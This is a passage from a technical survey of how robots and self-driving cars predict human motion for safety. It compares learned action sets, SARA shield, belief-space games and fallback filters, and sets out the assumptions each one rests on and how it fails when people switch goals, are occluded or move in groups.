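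For a driver on a straight road, the learned set is simply the range from the hardest braking to the strongest acceleration seen. The planner assumes that the driver may use any action in this range at any time. After 2.5 s, the vehicle could then be anywhere within a stretch of road of this length:

| Accelerations observed so far | Length of the stretch |
|---|---|
| Constant speed only | 0 m |
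| −0.5 to 1 m/s² | 4.7 m |
| −4 to 1 m/s² | 15.6 m |
| The full range, −8 to 8 m/s² | 50 m |

Suppose the driver has kept their acceleration between −0.5 and 1 m/s² and suddenly brakes at 4 m/s². The old prediction does not cover this, but after one observation the set includes the new action. Zhou and colleagues' simulations use steps of 0.25 s, in which the vehicle falls only 11 cm behind the predicted stretch. This delay is a small problem by itself, but as in the corridor example, the robot car may already be too close when its model changes. If the driver then brakes harder, at 8 m/s², the prediction is wrong again.

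The set is also smallest when the car first encounters the other vehicle and has the least data on it. Zhou and colleagues start from a small artificial set, and in one hardware test the learned set took about 4 s to stop growing. A more cautious design could use the full set for those first seconds.

In the basic method the set never shrinks, so a single emergency stop makes the car cautious for the rest of the encounter. Another version uses only the most recent observations, so it adapts when the driver calms down. In one comparison, it used the latest 30 observations. At one observation every 0.25 s, an emergency stop would no longer affect the set after about 7.5 s.

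Zhou and colleagues compared three planners in 300 simulations, in which a small robot car had to reach a target while another vehicle crossed its path. These are the results for a horizon of 2.5 s:

| Planner's assumption about the other vehicle | Runs without a collision | Collision-free runs that reached the target in time |
|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 40.3% | 100% |
| Full action set | 98.3% | 65.1% |
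| Learned action set | 100% | 100% |

The car sometimes hit the edge of the driving area when the planner used the full set, because the predictions left too little room. With the learned set, it reached its target as quickly as with the constant-velocity prediction and without collisions. However, the smallest gap between the vehicles was only about 6 cm, and the car was 26 cm long.

Zhou and colleagues state that their method has no theoretical guarantee of safety. The predicted region missed some of the sampled paths, partly because the prediction uses a simplified model of the vehicle. The planner may also reduce the required distance, incurring a large penalty, if it finds no other solution. A theorem from earlier work shows that the learned set approximates the true one well after enough observations, but only if the driver's actions are independent and always follow the same distribution.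 Real drivers meet neither condition. For example, someone braking now will probably still be braking a quarter of a second later.

In the simulations, a control program steered the other vehicle towards a fixed target. The hardware tests covered an oncoming, a slower and a faster vehicle, also without human drivers. The results therefore show that the set adapts quickly, but they do not measure how often human drivers leave it.

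### What the missing list costs

Neither design relies on a list of goals, so a missing goal cannot cause either to fail. The speed limit protects a worker who turns towards an unexpected door just as well as one who reaches for the expected screw. The drawback is that the prediction soon becomes too wide to use, like the growing disc in the first section. SARA shield is practical only because the arm stops long before that happens and counts as safe once it has stopped. A car that brakes from 50 km/h at 8 m/s² needs 1.7 s to stop, and it may stop somewhere unsafe, such as the middle of a junction.

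The shield also controls only whether the arm may continue along its planned path. If a worker's hand stays in the way, the arm waits or moves forward slowly, even when another path is free. A planner that infers the worker's goal could choose the free path from the start. The shield can work with such a planner because its proof holds for any planner. A wrong guess about the goal would then delay the task, but the arm would still stop before a dangerous contact.

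Learned bounds are smaller and extend the useful range of the prediction, but an action missing from the data can cause the same kind of failure as a goal missing from a list. The camera-based system's data are recordings of other people, collected before the robot starts work. The car's data are the last few seconds of one driver's behaviour, which may include no emergency braking until an emergency occurs.

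## What each guarantee assumes and how it fails

Each method described so far protects people only under certain conditions. For example, SARA shield protects a worker whose hands move no faster than 1.6 m/s, and the belief-space game protects a person whose next step fits a type the car has not ruled out.

| Method | What it promises | Actions it guards against | What must be true | Can the robot notice a violation? | What it then does | Tests |
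|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter, Fisac and colleagues | At most a 1% collision risk at each moment of a plan | Movements to positions with a probability above 1% | The person's position follows the predicted distribution | Yes, β falls | Widens its predictions and replans | Replayed walks of 16 people; real flights |
| Two-goal walker, Bansal and colleagues | The predicted set contains the person's path | Headings with a density of at least δ | Actions likely under the true goal are also likely under the belief | No | Replans with its latest belief | Simulation; one participant |
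| Left turn, Bajcsy and colleagues | A time by which the robot knows the driver's intent | Actions likely enough under a listed intent | A listed intent is the true one | Only with an added "model is wrong" hypothesis | Replans | Simulation |
| StROL, Mehta and colleagues | A smaller average error in the estimate, without proof | None | Pushes resemble the training data | No | Keeps learning | Simulation; 12 participants |
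| Roundabout filter, Tian and colleagues | No collision within two seconds | The range of controls in likely trajectories | The driver stays in that range | Yes, β falls | Returns towards the full tube | 20 simulated interactions per test; 200 recorded pairs of cars |
| SLIDE, Pandya and colleagues | Reaching an object without a collision | Torques from every mode above $b_{\min}$ | The inference hypothesis holds and the network is accurate | No | Uses the next forecast | 1,000 simulated trials |
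| Belief-space game, Hu and colleagues | Getting past the person without a failure | Actions of every type above $b_{\min}$ | The inference hypothesis holds and the value function is exact | Only if a discarded type regains probability | Readmits that type's actions | Exact computation in five dimensions; simulation in up to 200 |
| Certified filter, *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* | A failure rate of at most 0.79% from trusted starts | As in the belief-space game | Real encounters resemble the simulated ones | It predicts failures at the start only | Hands over control or uses another filter | 20,000 simulated runs |
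| SARA shield, Thumm and colleagues | No contact above the energy limits | Any movement at up to 1.6 m/s | People keep to the speed limit and do not move into a hurtful contact | No | Not applicable | Recordings of six people; one person beside a moving arm |
| Learned action set, Zhou and colleagues | No formal promise | Accelerations in the range observed so far | The driver does nothing new | Yes, after one time step | Enlarges the range | 300 simulations; hardware without human drivers |

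None of these tests counts how often real people leave an admissible set that depends on the robot's belief.

### One unexpected turn

Suppose someone is walking down a hall, and every hypothesis the robot considers predicts that they will walk past it. They then notice a glove they dropped beside the robot and turn towards the glove.

SARA shield already covers this turn, because it allows for movement in every direction. The other methods have to learn about the turn first.

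For the two-goal walker, let the belief in $g_1$, on the left, be 95%, and let the robot stand 90 degrees to the right of the person's midline. At δ = 0.02 the admissible headings extend to 91 degrees to the right, which just includes a turn towards the robot. At δ = 0.2 they extend only to 18 degrees. Observing the turn once then lowers the belief in $g_1$ to 26% and raises the heading's density to 0.23, which makes it admissible again. The recovery is this quick only because $g_2$ is on the robot's side. If the person has already passed the robot and turns right round, their heading is 135 degrees from the direction of each goal. Its density is then 0.006 at any belief, and the observation favours neither goal, so even at δ = 0.02 the robot's predictions never include the person continuing to walk back towards it.

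The quadcopter's model recovers faster from a turn that fits no goal. In the spill example without fading evidence, the probability of a sidestep after six steps towards the goal was below the planner's 1% threshold. Once the person has sidestepped, the model assigns a probability of 18% to another sidestep, 3% to two more in a row and 0.6% to three more. The last figure is below the threshold, so at first the planner keeps clear of the next two metres but not the third.

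The contingency planner for the left turn considers only two courses for the other driver. A driver who swerves around a pothole may follow neither, and the planner does not recover from this. Adding a "model is wrong" hypothesis would help only after the minimum detection time. StROL learns only from pushes, so it does not react to someone turning towards the arm.

The roundabout filter normally excludes a swerve into the robot. It may keep excluding it even as β falls, because its belief update uses the last two seconds of driving, and a swerve that began 0.2 s ago makes up only a tenth of that. SLIDE readmits an unexpected reach once its network forecasts it. Zhou and colleagues' planner readmits unexpected motion after one 0.25 s time step, but only up to the acceleration it has observed.

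In the belief-space game, whether the model allows for a person turning back depends on how the designer defines the types. If the only types are a pedestrian and a Segway rider, they limit only speed, so a pedestrian can turn back without having a goal in that direction. If the car has set aside the pedestrian type at a probability of 12%, one observation of the person stepping back at 1 m/s raises that probability to 73%. The 18-dimensional version adds nine goals. Each goal allows a small range of velocities around the one that leads to it, and a turn towards the car may fit none of them.

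Hu and colleagues measured what happens when people break the inference hypothesis in this larger version. They ran 1,000 trials per policy with a trained opponent, first confined to the admissible set and then free to leave it:

| Policy | Failures, opponent confined | Failures, opponent free |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely type | 40.7% | 62.5% |
| Contingency | 31.2% | 51.3% |
| Robust | 22.3% | 8.1% |
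| Deception Game | 5.7% | 36.4% |

The Deception Game policy's failure rate rose more than sixfold, to far above the 3.3% in the exact five-dimensional study. The robust policy failed less often against the free opponent, perhaps because this opponent had trained against a car that relies on its belief. But the robust policy got past the person within 10 s in only about 16% of those trials.

This concern also applies to the certified filter. Its 99.21% safe rate is for a single fixed opponent, and a turn five seconds into the encounter does not trigger a new check of the inference.

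### Changing goals after the robot is nearly certain

A person may also switch to a goal that is on the list, after the robot has almost ruled it out. Let $b$ be the belief in the new goal at that moment and $r$ the likelihood ratio of each observation in its favour. The number of observations needed to bring it back to the threshold $b_{\min}$ is

$$n=\left\lceil\frac{1}{\ln r}\left(\ln\frac{b_{\min}}{1-b_{\min}}-\ln\frac{b}{1-b}\right)\right\rceil .$$

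From a belief of 0.001, with a threshold of 0.2 and a ratio of 2, this gives 8 observations. At 10 observations per second they take 0.8 s, during which someone walking at 1.4 m/s covers 1.1 m. The table shows how the delay depends on the starting belief and the strength of the evidence:

| Belief in the new goal at the switch | Ratio of 2 | Ratio of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 observations, 0.4 m | 9 observations, 1.3 m |
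| 0.1% | 8 observations, 1.1 m | 31 observations, 4.3 m |
| 0.0001% | 18 observations, 2.5 m | 69 observations, 9.7 m |

Until then, the admissible set leaves out every action that only the new goal explains. One second of clear evidence (ten observations with a ratio of 2) is enough to lower a belief from 50% to 0.1%, so a belief that low is not unusual.

The two-goal walker's term for changing goals shortens this delay. If the model assumes a 1% chance before each observation that the person draws a new goal at random, and the ratio is again 2, the belief in the unlikely goal levels off at 0.5% and recovery takes five observations instead of eight. If the assumed chance is 10%, the belief levels off at 5% and recovery takes two observations, but the robot's belief in either goal can never exceed 95%. The crossing car has no such term because it updates its belief by Bayes' rule alone.

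Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *I've Changed My Mind*, studied this problem in a shared kitchen, where a person starts one of 30 recipes and switches to another partway through. A mistake there leads to extra steps rather than a collision. Some of the person's earlier actions may still be useful after the switch, since vegetables chopped for a salad can also go into a stew, so the robot tracks several subsets of those actions. When no subset fits any recipe it knows, the robot infers that the person has changed their mind. It then looks for older actions that could belong to the new recipe, starting with those that many recipes share. It uses these to plan its own steps, and again leaves the person the steps that reveal their goal.

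In simulation, Ghose and colleagues tested their method three times on each of the 870 ordered pairs of recipes. A pair took 28.7 steps on average when the person made no mistakes. They mainly compared their method with Recursive Bayesian, a filter that allows for changing goals but relies on a short history of actions. When the person kept one goal, both methods made their last wrong guess about halfway through the task. When the person switched goals, the new method settled on the right goal sooner and needed fewer extra steps, even if 10% of the person's actions were mistakes. The paper shows these comparisons mainly in charts.

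In a demonstration with a real robot, one of the researchers switched from a berry smoothie to a fruit parfait by putting yogurt in a glass instead of the blender. The new method detected the switch quickly, while Recursive Bayesian performed poorly until the final step.

This test does not slow down as the robot becomes more certain of a recipe, because an action that fits no known way to finish that recipe rules it out, however long the person has followed it. It would be hard to apply the same idea to walking, because the noisily rational model gives every step some probability. The robot also needs 2 to 5 s to choose each action, and a walker would cover 2.8 to 7 m in that time. The method assumes a known list of goals, full knowledge of every action and strict turn-taking. In the simulations, each person switched goals at most once.

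### Hidden and mistracked people

Most of these analyses treat the person's position as known. Tian and colleagues explicitly assume that both cars' positions are known at all times. The belief-space equation guards against measurement errors up to a fixed bound, but Hu and colleagues leave occlusion, where something hides a person from the sensors, to future work.

A tracking error affects both the estimated position and the belief. In the two-goal example, suppose the robot observes the walker ten times per second. The person walks straight ahead at 1.4 m/s, or 14 cm per observation, and passes behind a table. The tracker can now detect only one shoulder and shifts its position estimate 15 cm to the left. The robot records a heading of 47 degrees to the left, and its belief in $g_1$ jumps from 50% to 89%, although the person has not turned. Random jitter distorts the belief less, because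 an error to the left in one position makes the next step look like a turn to the right, which offsets the first error. A lasting shift is not offset until the person comes back into full view.

While the person is completely hidden, the robot receives no evidence, so its belief does not change even if the person changes direction or goal.

There is little experimental evidence on this. Gupta, Aladum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Goal Delivery*, simulated a robot that has to catch up with a moving target in a crowd. In their main study, the robot knew the exact position of the target and of every pedestrian within 15 m. In a second study, it tracked the target with a forward-facing detector that missed it 10% of the time. With 200 pedestrians, the best planner's success rate fell from 98% to about 90%. The robot still knew exactly where the nearby pedestrians were, so the results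 do not show whether it would hit someone it had lost track of.

Random misses are also a poor model of occlusion. If a detector randomly misses a person 10% of the time and looks twice per second, the chance of four misses in a row, a two-second gap, is one in 10,000. But everyone who walks behind a pillar can be hidden for that long. Pagliarani and colleagues recommend testing robots under varying noise and occlusion and checking whether they become less cautious again once the uncertainty is resolved.

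### Several people at once

With two possible goals per person, each additional walker adds two position variables and one belief to the joint state. The joint state has six dimensions for the wheeled robot and one walker, and twelve for the robot and three walkers. If people choose their goals jointly, as a family does, the number of beliefs grows much faster. For six people with four possible goals each, the robot needs 18 belief values if it treats each person separately, but 4,095 if it tracks every combination of goals.

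Gupta and colleagues keep a separate belief for each pedestrian and plan around only the nearest six. Their robot moves through a 50 m square with up to 200 people, where the nearest six are typically within about 5 m. At the highest density, a planner that chose steering and speed together reached the target with no safety violation in 97% of 500 trials. Two planners that fixed a path first and then adjusted only the speed did so in 66% and 44% of trials. A violation meant the robot came within 1 m of someone while moving, so the count excludes people who walked up to a stationary robot.

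These results show that a robot can plan with many separate beliefs in real time. They don't show whether treating people separately is safe, because the simulated pedestrians walked towards their goals without reacting to the robot or to one another. In real crowds, people step aside for each other, and a robot that treats them separately may mistake such a step for evidence of a different goal. Bajcsy's simulation with five robots and ten people included such avoidance, although the prediction model left it out. All five robots still reached their goals safely, but this was a single demonstration.

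Safety filters often take the shortcut of analysing the robot with each person separately, as Hu and colleagues do for their scenes with several agents. This can fail in the corridor example, where the four-second tube for one person extends to 2.1 m. If one person is 3 m behind the robot and another is 3 m in front, both walking towards it at 1 m/s, the robot passes each pairwise check because it can retreat from that person. But retreating from one means driving towards the other, and even if the robot stands still, both reach the contact distance of 0.5 m after 2.5 s. To be safe for four seconds, it needs more than 2.1 m on each side and gaps that add up to more than 9 m.

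### When a fallback starts in time

One reply to all these objections is that the robot can fall back on worst-case protection when its model fails, as the roundabout filter does and *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* recommends. After switching, the robot no longer depends on its guess about what the person wants.

The switch must come while a safe action still exists. Let $d_{\text{full}}$ be the edge of the full tube, $t_d$ the time the robot takes to notice the problem, and $c$ the speed at which the gap closes meanwhile. The gap $d$ when the person starts to approach must satisfy

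$$d > d_{\text{full}} + c\,t_d .$$

In the one-person corridor, with the robot standing still and a delay of 0.8 s, the gap must exceed 2.1 + 0.8 = 2.9 m. A robot that never trusted its model could safely wait until the gap shrank to just over 2.1 m. Trusting the model therefore gains nothing if the designer requires worst-case protection, because the robot saves space only by entering the full tube.

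The fallback still helps when a person's motion is not the worst case. Suppose the robot stands 1.5 m from someone who walks 1 m towards it and stops. If the robot never reacts, the gap shrinks to the contact distance of 0.5 m. If the robot reacts after 0.8 s by retreating, the gap never falls below 0.62 m.

A robot could reduce the extra distance by comparing each observed action with the set it had assumed and switching at the first mismatch, without waiting for its belief to change. If a person sets off towards a goal to which the robot had assigned a probability of 0.1%, this could take one observation instead of eight. But the tracking error behind the table would look like a sharp turn and could trigger the same switch, so a robot with a poor tracker would keep stopping unnecessarily.

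The fallback also has to address the failure that occurred. The full tube allows for any action the person might take, but the robot still measures the gap from the person's estimated position. If the tracker places the person half a metre too far away, the fallback starts half a metre too late, and if it misses the person completely, the fallback does not start at all. Falling back to the full tubes would not have helped the robot caught between two people, because its pairwise tubes were already the full ones. A learned fallback can also fail by itself, as the robust policy's 22.3% failure rate shows.

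Pagliarani and colleagues note that a filter that acts only at the boundary may have no feasible action left or may intervene abruptly, so they want safety to shape the robot's plan from an early stage. The belief-space game does this by building safety into the car's policy. Before every step, SARA shield has ready a stopping maneuver it has already checked. A car could use this approach only where stopping is safe.
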